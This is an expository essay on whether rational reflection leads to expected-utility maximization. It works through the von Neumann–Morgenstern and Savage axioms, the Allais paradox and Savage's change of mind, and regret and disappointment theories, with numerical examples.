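# Whether Rational Reflection Leads to Expected-Utility Maximization: Allais Preferences, Ambiguity Aversion and Fair Lotteries

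## Expected utility and what it means to endorse a preference on reflection

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it doesn't know what will result. An agent that follows the theory gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the largest total. Economists have built much of their work on this rule since the 1940s, both to predict behaviour and to give advice.

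People depart from the rule in regular patterns. Many give up more for certainty than any set of utilities can explain. Many prefer a bet at known odds to a similar bet at unknown odds, and some would rather toss a coin for a prize than hand it to one of two people with equal claims. Some keep to their choices even after hearing which principle they have broken. Decision theorists have argued since the early 1950s over whether such people are making a mistake, and whether more thought or intelligence would lead them to follow the rule.

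### Outcomes, utilities and a small bet

Suppose someone with no other money can take $40 or accept a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Heads and tails are the states, the ways the world might turn out that the chooser does not control. Taking the $40 and taking the bet are the acts. Each act leads to one outcome in each state, and a full description of an outcome includes everything about it that matters to the chooser. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the chooser values it.

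Let the utility of a sum of money, for this person, be its square root. Then $0, $40 and $100 have utilities of 0, about 6.3, and 10. The expected utility of the bet is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is less than 6.3, so the chooser takes the $40 even though the bet pays $50 on average. In general, if act f leads to outcome f(s) in state s, and P(s) is the probability of that state, then

EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all the states.

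The earliest version of the rule averaged money instead of utility. As Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*, Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout, and the St. Petersburg game showed the problem with this. The game pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼, $4 with probability ⅛, and so on without end. Each term adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of a person's total wealth instead, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. By that formula, the game is worth only $2 to someone who owns nothing else.

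Bernoulli gave everyone the same utility function, whereas modern theorists let each person have their own and infer it from that person's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the lottery seems exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of ¾, then Bangkok has a utility of ¾ on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but changing them doesn't affect the ratios between differences in utility.

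### The axioms

This way of measuring utility takes for granted that the traveller values lotteries at their expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found in 1944 what an agent's preferences must be like for that to hold. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ∼ B when it is indifferent between them. Write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The four axioms are these:

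- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then there is some probability p at which B ∼ pA + (1−p)C.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

All four axioms have critics. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different, such as teaching two more people to read and helping two more people live to sixty. Continuity conflicts with many people's feeling that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, though the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

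The independence axiom matters most for what follows. By this axiom, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails". Both gambles give water on tails, and nobody will drink it together with the tea or the coffee, so it seems to give no reason to reverse the preference. An expected utility maximizer always obeys the axiom, because the expected utility of pA + (1−p)C is p·EU(A) + (1−p)·EU(C), and the second term cancels when this is compared with the expected utility of pB + (1−p)C.

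Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage worked with acts and states alone and derived the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates the principle with four bets on a horse race.

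| Winner | Bet f pays | Bet g pays | Bet f′ pays | Bet g′ pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse A | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Horse B | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Horse C | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If horse C wins, f and g pay the same, and so do f′ and g′. If A or B wins, f′ pays what f pays and g′ pays what g pays. So anyone who prefers g to f should prefer g′ to f′. In symbols, let f_E h be the act with the outcomes of f if event E occurs and the outcomes of h if it does not. Then, for any acts f, g, h and j, f_E h ≽ g_E h if and only if f_E j ≽ g_E j.

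Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrats won, so he buys it without waiting. Savage knew of no other principle outside logic that people accept so readily. But the businessman compares only two acts, and Pawitan and Lee point out that the story better fits the simpler idea of dominance, that an act is better if it is better however things turn out. Someone can accept dominance among outcomes and still doubt that a preference between f and g settles the preference between f′ and g′. The principle also requires that the choice of act not change the chances of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot treat "I live to eighty" as a state in Savage's sense, because quitting changes the chance of living that long.

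Independence and the sure-thing principle both assume separability, which *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) puts at the core of expected utility theory. Separability means that what happens in one state contributes to the value of an act regardless of what would have happened in the others. Most of the disputed departures from expected utility theory violate this assumption.

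### What a representation theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms fix a single probability function along with the utilities. Results of this form are called representation theorems.

The axioms of expected utility theory concern the pattern of an agent's preferences and leave open what goes on in the agent's mind. A shopkeeper who works by habit and has never calculated with probabilities still maximizes expected utility, in the sense of the representation theorem, if the shopkeeper's preferences fit the axioms. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses an argument by the philosopher Lyle Zynda, who observed that the same preferences also fit a different model, in which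 the agent's degrees of belief do not obey the probability calculus and the agent maximizes something other than expected utility.

So the theorems support the theory less than they may seem to. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems cannot justify the rule of maximizing expected utility at all. At the least, a theorem has only the authority of its axioms. If someone rejects independence, telling them that their choices don't maximize expected utility for any utility function only restates that they reject independence.

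A defender of the axioms therefore has to say what is wrong with breaking them, and Buchak separates two kinds of answer. One treats the axioms as rules of consistency for preferences, much as logic supplies rules of consistency for beliefs. The other treats them as part of taking the means to one's ends. When the results of an act are uncertain, an agent can't just pick the act that achieves the agent's ends, so expected utility theory recommends the act that does best on average. It is a substantive question why an agent should rank acts by their average result rather than give extra weight to the worst case.

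### Why ordinary caution is no departure

A person can turn down a gamble in favour of its average payout and still be maximizing expected utility. The person who took the $40 was maximizing expected utility even while accepting $10 less than the coin bet pays on average. For that person, going from $0 to $25 adds as much utility as going from $25 to $100, so the coin bet is worth exactly $25. A utility function like this, on which each further dollar adds less utility than the last, is concave. Within expected utility theory, being averse to monetary risk is the same thing as having a concave utility function.

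This equation does not distinguish between two kinds of people whom common sense would consider different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who each prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but wants a very large upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory can explain either choice only through the utility function, so it represents the second drinker as wanting the second cup less than the first, which is false. A theorist who treats utility as merely a convenient summary of choices may not object.

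Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that even everyday caution is hard to explain with a curved utility function. If a risk-averse expected utility maximizer would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar to that person must fall by at least one eleventh with every $210 of added wealth. That decline compounds so fast that the person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars, though few people who refuse the small bet would refuse the large one.

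A single cautious choice always fits some utility curve, so the departures from expected utility at issue here are sets of choices that no such curve fits. In the best-known example, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people prefer a sure prize to a slightly risky better one, but reverse that preference when both prizes become unlikely. No assignment of utilities to sums of money yields both choices. In ambiguity aversion, no single assignment of probabilities fits the bets people prefer.

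### Three verdicts on a departure, and Gilboa's test

A choice of this kind may be a slip, which the chooser would take back on seeing it clearly. Savage said this of his own answers to such problems, which Allais gave him in 1952. The choice may instead be a stable irrationality, where the chooser understands the objection and stands by the choice, but is wrong to do so. Or it may reflect a legitimate attitude, in which case the axiom is too strict and the theory should allow such choices.

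In *Questions in Decision Theory*, the economist Itzhak Gilboa (2010) offers a test for distinguishing mistakes from other behavior. A way of behaving is rational for a given person if that person does not wish to change it when shown an analysis of it that contains no new facts. Someone whose preferences run in a circle, and who is embarrassed when a theorist points this out, fails the test. A gambler's regret after losing a bet does not count as failing, because the loss is a new fact.

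Gilboa uses the test to decide whether theorists should teach an axiom or revise the theory when experiments show people breaking it. If people want to change their choices after hearing the axiom explained, teaching helps them by their own standards. If they don't, they will keep choosing the same way, and the theory has failed both as advice and as description. Gilboa thinks mistakes in updating probabilities call for teaching, because most people who make them come to agree that they were wrong. But Gilboa treats the complaint that people lack the data to form probabilities for many events as a challenge to the theory itself. Whether violations of independence call for teaching or revision is then a question for experiment, and the answer may vary with education, profession or culture.

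The standard is deliberately lenient. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) pair it with a more demanding one in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. A choice is objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. If followers of Allais and followers of Savage hear each other's arguments and neither side changes its mind, both sides' choices are subjectively but not objectively rational.

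Gilboa acknowledges an awkward consequence of this test. Suppose two people, A and B, make the choices that Allais described, and a theorist explains independence to both. A understands and wants to change. B understands nothing and so doesn't want to change. By the test, A was irrational and B was rational. People who persist may therefore not have weighed the axiom and rejected it, and some who give way may only be deferring to an expert. Reflective endorsement is a stricter notion. It means keeping a preference after understanding what it implies and hearing the best arguments against it, so an experimenter looking for it has to check comprehension as well as persistence. Gilboa's test is also hard to apply to anything one cannot talk to, such as the organizations, animals and computer programs he mentions.

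It is disputed whether a preference can be irrational even if the agent endorses it with full understanding. Gilboa's test rules this out because it makes the agent the final judge. Anyone who wants to call such a preference irrational needs a standard other than the agent's endorsement, and the usual one is whether the preference leaves the agent worse off by the agent's own values. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that preferences that violate separability are not irrational by this standard. The argument largely depends on whether a person's ends can include facing one gamble rather than another, or only the outcomes that gambles lead to.

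### Three claims about convergence

The idea that reflection or intelligence leads to expected-utility maximization can mean several things. Psychological convergence is the claim that people who reflect move toward the axioms, which can be tested by giving people the arguments and watching what they choose. Normative convergence is the claim that they ought to do so, which depends on whether the arguments are good. Forced convergence is the claim that competition, exploitation by others or an agent's own efforts to correct itself will remove departures from the axioms, whether or not anyone endorses them on reflection. Some writers on artificial intelligence rely on a version of forced convergence when they predict that advanced systems will behave as expected utility maximizers.

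Any of these can hold without the others. Students might all adopt independence because their lecturer sounded sure of it, which would be no evidence that the axiom is correct. A sound argument for the axiom might also persuade nobody. A firm might go bankrupt because of preferences that its owners understood and endorsed to the end, and a plain mistake might cost so little, or happen so rarely, that no competitor ever profits from it.

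## The Allais choices and the sure-thing principle

The problem that Allais put to Savage in 1952 consists of two decisions about gambles with known odds. In dollars, the first decision is between these two:

- Gamble 1: $1 million for certain.
- Gamble 2: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second decision is between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.
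- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. A million dollars is already a fortune, and a chance of $5 million doesn't seem worth even a small risk of ending up with nothing. In the second decision they will probably get nothing either way, and a 10% chance of winning looks much like an 11% chance, so the larger prize seems the better bet.

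No utility function yields both choices. If someone who maximizes expected utility prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

u(1M) > 0.89u(1M) + 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1M) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0).

If the same person prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10u(5M) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1M) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1M),

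which contradicts the earlier result. Put the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $5 million at 1. Gamble 1 is then the better choice if a million has a utility above 10/11, and Gamble 4 is the better choice if it has a utility below 10/11. A very cautious person will be above that line and a bolder one below it, but nobody can be on both sides.

A lottery with 100 equally likely tickets shows where the conflict comes from.

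| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

In the first decision, tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million whichever gamble the person takes, and in the second they pay nothing either way. The options in each decision differ only on tickets 90 to 100, where Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 pays the same as Gamble 2. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should therefore prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

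The choices also conflict with the independence axiom, which is stated in terms of probabilities rather than tickets. Let L be a lottery with ten chances in eleven of $5 million and one chance in eleven of nothing. Gamble 1 mixes an 11% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of $1 million, and Gamble 2 mixes an 11% chance of L with the same 89% chance of $1 million. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same mixtures, except that the 89% share pays nothing. Independence rules out a change of preference when only the shared part changes. As Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox*, this derivation also requires people to treat a lottery over lotteries as equal to a simple lottery with the same final odds, so someone could keep independence and give up that principle instead. Most theorists have attributed the conflict to a failure of independence, partly because this makes rival theories easier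 to build.

A related problem, which also goes back to Allais, scales down the chances of winning. Decision theorists call it the common-ratio problem because the ratio between the two chances stays the same. In a version on the website Read the Sequences, the first decision is between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and the second is between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. Multiplying both chances in the first decision by 0.34 gives the second, so an expected utility maximizer who takes the sure $24,000 must also take the 34% chance. People who take the sure sum and then the 33% chance violate independence again.

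### Savage changes his mind

Savage is usually thought to have met Allais's problem over lunch at a conference on risk, held in Paris in May 1952 by the CNRS, the French national research centre. Savage presented an early version of his axioms, and the economist Paul Samuelson defended the independence axiom. Allais led a small group of French critics. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts that Allais asked Savage during a lunch break to choose in two hypothetical situations, and that Savage's answers together violated one of his own axioms. The conference proceedings don't mention the problem, which Allais wrote up that summer.

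Savage described the episode two years later, using prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. He admitted that he had immediately chosen Gambles 1 and 4 and still felt drawn to them. But he had since pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each situation, 89 of the tickets pay the same under either gamble, so he reasoned that the decision should depend on the other eleven. On those tickets, the choice in both situations is between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. Savage found that he would keep the $500,000, so he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that he had "corrected an error" by reversing his initial preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.

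Savage compared the error to one a man might make when buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference in the total price seems trivial. Then he reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, and he realizes that the temptation was a mistake.

### The steps of Savage's argument

Savage assigned prizes to tickets in a way that makes the two decisions look alike. Hagen objected in 1972 that other assignments give the same odds. Suppose Gamble 4 pays its $5 million on tickets 1 to 10 instead of 90 to 99. It still gives a 10% chance of $5 million, but Gambles 3 and 4 now pay the same only on tickets 11 to 89. If we strike out those tickets in both decisions, the two decisions no longer match on the tickets that remain. Mongin accepts the objection and calls Savage's reasoning specious.

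That verdict seems too harsh. Hagen's example shows that the argument needs a further premise, that moving prizes between equally likely tickets makes no difference. Given that premise, a person who prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 under Savage's assignment must also prefer it under Hagen's. Allais could not consistently reject the premise, since his complaint concerned how the values of a gamble's outcomes are spread around their average, and moving prizes between equally likely tickets doesn't change that spread. Someone who cares what the other gamble would have paid on the same ticket, as people who fear regret do, can reject it. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the debate over independence could be refocused on this premise, called the reduction principle, and on transitivity.

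If ticket 50 comes up, the choice of gamble will have made no difference. Savage infers that the chooser can ignore ticket 50 when choosing, and this inference is the sure-thing principle. Samuelson argued similarly at the conference that if two compound lotteries give the same thing when some event occurs, a preference between them can depend only on what they give when it doesn't. Allais replied that Samuelson was judging the options as they would look after part of the uncertainty had been resolved. The chooser has to decide before that, when the shared outcome is still possible and may affect how good the rest of the gamble is.

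Dietrich and colleagues help locate the disagreement by distinguishing Savage's formal axiom, which compares whole acts, from the everyday principle behind the businessman story. Under that principle, you should prefer f to g if you prefer f assuming some event occurs and are indifferent assuming it doesn't. People with Allais preferences can agree that, assuming a ticket from 90 to 100 is drawn, a sure $1 million is better than ten chances in eleven of $5 million. They deny that this settles the choice between Gambles 3 and 4, because before the draw Gamble 3 offers only an 11% chance of $1 million.

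Even if we grant the principle, it requires only that the two choices match. Someone who prefers the ten chances in eleven should keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Savage instead kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because of what he called purely personal taste. Dietrich and colleagues observe that this taste was as much an automatic reaction as his initial preference for Gamble 4. The question he asked himself also compared a sure sum with a risky one, so his answer may have reflected the same attraction to certainty that makes Gamble 1 appealing.

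Savage now had two conflicting preferences, for Gamble 4 under Allais's description and for Gamble 3 under the ticket table, and nothing in the argument determines which he should give up. Dietrich and colleagues attribute the conflict to the different comparisons that the two descriptions prompt. Allais's description of the second decision leads people to compare a 90% with an 89% chance of missing a fortune, which seem nearly equal. The table leads them to compare a small chance of missing it with no chance at all. The car buyer can likewise compare $93.85 with the price of a car or with nothing. Savage never explained why one comparison is right and the other wrong. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that he dropped his preference for Gamble 4 because he approved of the ticket table as the way to look at the problem. His approval is unsurprising, since his theory describes decisions in terms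 of acts, states and outcomes, as the table does.

Some economists want to help people make the choices they would make without lapses of attention, knowledge or self-control. They often suppose that everyone has latent preferences that obey the axioms, and that the lapses cause the violations. Dietrich and colleagues looked for such a lapse behind Savage's first preference for Gamble 4 and didn't find one. Savage knew every prize and probability, made no slip in reasoning and showed no weakness of will. At most he overlooked a different way of viewing the gambles. His change of mind therefore doesn't justify an adviser in treating Gamble 3 as what other people really want. Someone who goes through the same steps but doesn't share Savage's approval of the table may still prefer Gamble 4, or may return to it as soon as they reread Allais's version.

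Dietrich and colleagues do credit Savage with showing how a person can reason their way into satisfying the axiom, which many defenders of axioms leave out. The philosopher John Broome has argued that believing rationality requires something of you does not by itself give you a way to reason yourself into complying. Savage reasoned about prizes and tickets, by a rule that seemed right to him, and ended up satisfying the axiom. He was entitled to recommend the same reasoning to others, even if they might reject it after equally careful thought.

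### Allais's rational man

Mongin concluded from the proceedings of the Paris conference that Allais meant his problem as an argument about what a rational person may choose, although economists usually cite it as evidence that expected utility theory fails to predict behaviour. Munier (2022), in *Sur une importante conjecture historique de Philippe Mongin*, finds further support for that reading. Allais had little reason to refute the theory as a description of how people choose, because almost nobody at the conference defended it as one. Samuelson called it rather insignificant for that purpose and defended it only as a norm.

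In Mongin's reconstruction, Allais started from this agreement about the "real man" and asked how the theory applies to the "rational man". The axioms can't answer that question, because the same question arises about them. Allais then proposed a minimal definition of rationality under risk. Rational people have preferences that form a consistent ranking, and they use objective probabilities where these exist. They also respect dominance, which means they prefer one gamble to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings and a better chance of reaching some level. The Allais choices meet all three conditions. Gamble 3, for example, has the better chance of paying at least $1 million and Gamble 4 the better chance of paying $5 million, so neither dominates.

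A defender of expected utility could say that this definition leaves out the axiom in dispute. Allais therefore added what he called an experimental definition of rationality, based on the choices of people whom everyone would agree to call rational. The paradox belongs to this part of his argument. According to Allais, very prudent people of this sort choose Gambles 1 and 4, and have reasons for doing so.

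The main reason is that certainty can matter in itself. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), Allais said that the paradox is only apparent and reflects "the preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty". He held that each outcome has a psychological value to a person, independent of any choice between gambles. Expected utility theory considers only the average of these values, but a person facing a risk may also care how widely they spread around it. Gamble 1 has no spread, and a prudent person may accept a much lower average to keep that certainty. Gambles 3 and 4 are both far from certain, so the same person has no security to protect and can choose the one with the larger average.

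Mongin doubts that such reasons show the choices to be rational, if rationality means consistency. A consistency standard does not determine how much weight certainty should get or how fast the value of additional money should decline. The reasons do support the weaker conclusion that someone who departs from expected utility need not be irrational. Allais needed only this conclusion to answer Samuelson, who had claimed that the axioms follow from the notion of rationality under risk.

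Allais sometimes went further and wrote that obeying independence could itself be irrational for some people. Mongin makes sense of this by reading the "rational man" as someone who chooses by general rules that he is prepared to answer for, and who keeps to them even in front of an opponent. Suppose his considered rule is to take security when it is available and otherwise to choose the higher average. If that rule permits only Gambles 1 and 4, he can obey the independence axiom only by breaking the rule. Mongin doubts that Allais worked the argument out this far.

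People's choices bear on what is rational partly because Savage recommended his axioms as principles that nobody would want to break deliberately. If careful people break one deliberately and see no reason to stop, his recommendation no longer supports that axiom. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer 1986) similarly argues that Savage's case for the axioms relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

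Allais's evidence came from a 1952 survey of about a hundred people, whom he chose for their training in probability. Of their answers to the paradox, 46% violated expected utility theory. The questionnaire contained many other problems, and Allais reported that no utility function could account for all of any one respondent's answers. But training in probability is a poor measure of rationality in Mongin's sense, and a questionnaire can't show whether people would stand by their answers, so later experimenters gave their subjects arguments for and against the choices. By Allais's standard, Savage's choices are also evidence for expected utility theory, since few people have thought harder about such choices, and Savage ended up choosing Gambles 1 and 3.

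### Whether outcomes on different tickets can complement each other

Allais's case can't rest on certainty alone, because similar reversals occur where no option is certain. At the Paris conference, Morlat, one of the French critics, proposed an example with prizes in francs and a chance of the guillotine.

| | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, option A | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
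| First decision, option B | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| Second decision, option A | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| Second decision, option B | 50% | – | – | 50% |

Morlat said that many people thought to be reasonable chose A in the first decision and B in the second, because the 49% and 50% risks of death in the second seem very similar. In each decision, A and B share a 48% chance of the same outcome, which is 1,000 francs in the first and death in the second. The two decisions are otherwise identical, so independence requires the same choice in both.

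Allais had a second, more general reason that covers such cases. He argued that the chances in a lottery complement each other, so one cannot value each in isolation. Goods are complements when having one makes the other worth more, as with a left and a right shoe. In the Allais problem, a million on tickets 90 to 100 is worth more when tickets 1 to 89 also pay a million, because the million is then certain.

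Savage's defenders can reply, as they would about the tea and the water, that only one ticket comes up, so the prize on ticket 50 can't improve the prize on ticket 100. Allais could accept this and still say that the person is choosing a whole gamble, and that certainty is a feature of the gamble rather than of any single ticket.

The table argument assumes that such features don't count. Anyone who strikes out tickets 1 to 89 is already assuming that the outcomes on those tickets don't complement the outcomes on the others, and the table gives no independent reason to think so. A defender of the Allais choices can therefore reject this assumption, as Buchak does in a theory where an outcome's weight can depend on its rank within the gamble. Or they can keep the assumption and dispute the entries in the table, by arguing that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is a worse outcome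 than just getting nothing.

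## Regret, disappointment and what counts as an outcome

Someone who picks Gamble 2 in the first Allais decision and draws ticket 100 wins nothing, knowing that Gamble 1 would have paid a million dollars. That may feel much worse than losing an ordinary raffle. A person who expects to feel this way has a reason to take Gamble 1 that the dollar amounts in the table don't include.

In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) distinguish two comparisons that can produce the bad feeling. Regret comes from comparing what a person got with what another option would have given in the same state, and disappointment from comparing it with what the chosen option would have given in other states. If ticket 100 is drawn, someone who chose Gamble 2 can regret not taking Gamble 1. They can also be disappointed, because each of the other 99 tickets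 would have paid at least a million.

### Regret theory

Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that expected utility theory seems to fail because theorists describe outcomes by money alone. People who learn that another option would have turned out better feel a loss, and may give up some money to avoid it. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. Let c(x) be the value someone puts on x when they have nothing to compare it with. If they choose f over g and state s occurs, the result is worth

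c(f(s)) + R(c(f(s)) − c(g(s))).

R is negative if g would have done better and positive if g would have done worse. Comparing this with the value of choosing g over f gives the rule that the person prefers f if

Σ P(s) · Q(c(f(s)) − c(g(s))) > 0, where Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

Without regret, Q(d) equals d and the rule is expected utility. For a regret-averse person, Q grows faster than d, so one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

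For example, suppose Q(d) = d + d² for positive d, Q(−d) = −Q(d), and $0, $1 million and $5 million have values of 0, 0.9 and 1. An expected utility maximizer with these values takes Gambles 2 and 4. For the regret-averse person, Gamble 1's advantage on ticket 100 counts for 0.01 × Q(0.9) = 0.0171. Gamble 2's advantage when it pays $5 million counts for only 0.10 × Q(0.1) = 0.011, so they take Gamble 1.

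Now suppose Gambles 3 and 4 each have their own draw. There is a 9.9% chance that only Gamble 3 wins, an 8.9% chance that only Gamble 4 wins, and a 1.1% chance that both win. Gamble 3's advantage counts for 0.099 × Q(0.9), or about 0.169. Gamble 4's counts for 0.089 × Q(1) + 0.011 × Q(0.1), or about 0.179, so the person takes Gamble 4 and has made the Allais choices.

If a single ticket decides both gambles, as in Savage's table, the person takes Gamble 3 instead. Tickets 1 to 89 drop out because Q(0) is 0, which leaves the same comparison as in the first decision, 0.0171 against 0.011. Savage changed his own answers in the same way but explained the change differently. Baccelli and Mongin point out that regret criteria satisfy the sure-thing principle because they compare options state by state. Loomes and Sugden's theory yields the Allais choices only if we assume that the gambles are settled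 by separate draws.

So a regret-averse person cares how the prizes in two lotteries line up, even when the odds in each stay the same. This can lead them to take a lottery with plainly worse odds. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give this example, with prizes in euros:

| | State 1 (18%) | State 2 (20%) | State 3 (42%) | State 4 (20%) |
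|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery L1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Lottery L2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30, but L1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9 and L2 only a 58% chance. L1 therefore stochastically dominates L2, in the sense Allais had in mind. In state 4, however, the holder of L1 gets nothing and misses the €30 that L2 pays. If c is the number of euros and Q is the same as before, L1's advantages in states 2 and 3 count for 0.20 × 462 + 0.42 × 90 = 130.2, and L2's in states 1 and 4 count for 0.18 × 90 + 0.20 × 930 = 202.2. The person therefore chooses L2, and would still do so if the regret term were d²/100 instead of d².

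In 1992, Loomes and colleagues offered 90 subjects this choice, with payoffs in pounds a third as large, and 42% took the dominated lottery. Other experimenters found that such effects are much smaller when the lotteries are described in words instead of a table, so the layout may have prompted some of these choices. Allais could not have defended choosing the dominated lottery as he defended choosing Gambles 1 and 4, because he held that rationality requires respecting dominance.

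Regret can also make preferences circular. Suppose three states are equally likely, and bet A pays 0, 10 and 20 in them, bet B pays 10, 20 and 0, and bet C pays 20, 0 and 10. B beats A by 10 in two states, but A beats B by 20 in the other, so a regret-averse person prefers A. By the same reasoning they prefer B to C and C to A, although all three bets offer the same chance of each payoff. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to choices among more than two options. Under their version, a person with circular preferences between pairs does not lose everything to a trader who charges for one swap after another.

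### Disappointment theory

Loomes and Sugden proposed a separate theory of disappointment in 1986, and Bell had published one the year before. In the formula that Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, gives for Loomes and Sugden's version, a gamble that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ has the value

V = Σ pᵢ · [u(xᵢ) + D(u(xᵢ) − U)].

Here u is the utility of an outcome considered by itself, and U is the utility the person expected from the gamble. D is negative for results worse than expected and positive for better ones. Loomes and Sugden assume that D is concave below zero and convex above it, so one large disappointment hurts more than several small ones with the same total, and one large pleasant surprise is likewise worth more than several small ones.

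This example applies the formula to the Allais gambles, with the utilities still at 0, 0.9 and 1. It sets U to the gamble's expected utility, and D(h) to h² when an outcome's utility exceeds U by h and −h² when it falls short of U by h.

| | Expected utility | Effect of D | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.901 | −0.007 | 0.894 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.099 | +0.062 | 0.161 |
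| Gamble 4 | 0.100 | +0.072 | 0.172 |

Gamble 2 has slightly more expected utility than Gamble 1, but a person who gets nothing from it falls 0.901 short of what they expected. Even at a 1% chance, that shortfall outweighs the extra expected utility. The person expects little from Gamble 4, so getting nothing is a shortfall of only 0.1, and winning is a large surprise. They therefore choose Gambles 1 and 4, whether or not the same ticket decides the outcomes of the gambles.

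This is close to Allais's claim that the chances in a lottery complement each other. The value of getting nothing on ticket 100 depends on what the other tickets would have paid. The sure-thing principle rules out this dependence if outcomes are sums of money. Starmer also notes that the theory resembles a model Allais published in 1979, in which a gamble's value depends on the spread of its utilities as well as their average.

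### Whether to heed regret

Loomes and Sugden held in 1982 that it is rational to want to avoid regret. Herweg and colleagues cite a 2015 discussion by Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker for the opposing arguments. The dispute is easier to follow if we separate feeling regret from letting anticipated regret affect a choice.

Regret is often unreasonable. Someone who took L1 because it had the better odds made no mistake, and was only unlucky if state 4 occurred. But a person who knows they will feel regret anyway has the same sort of reason to avoid it as to avoid a headache. L2 pays 36 cents less than L1 on average, which is a small price if it saves them an evening of regret.

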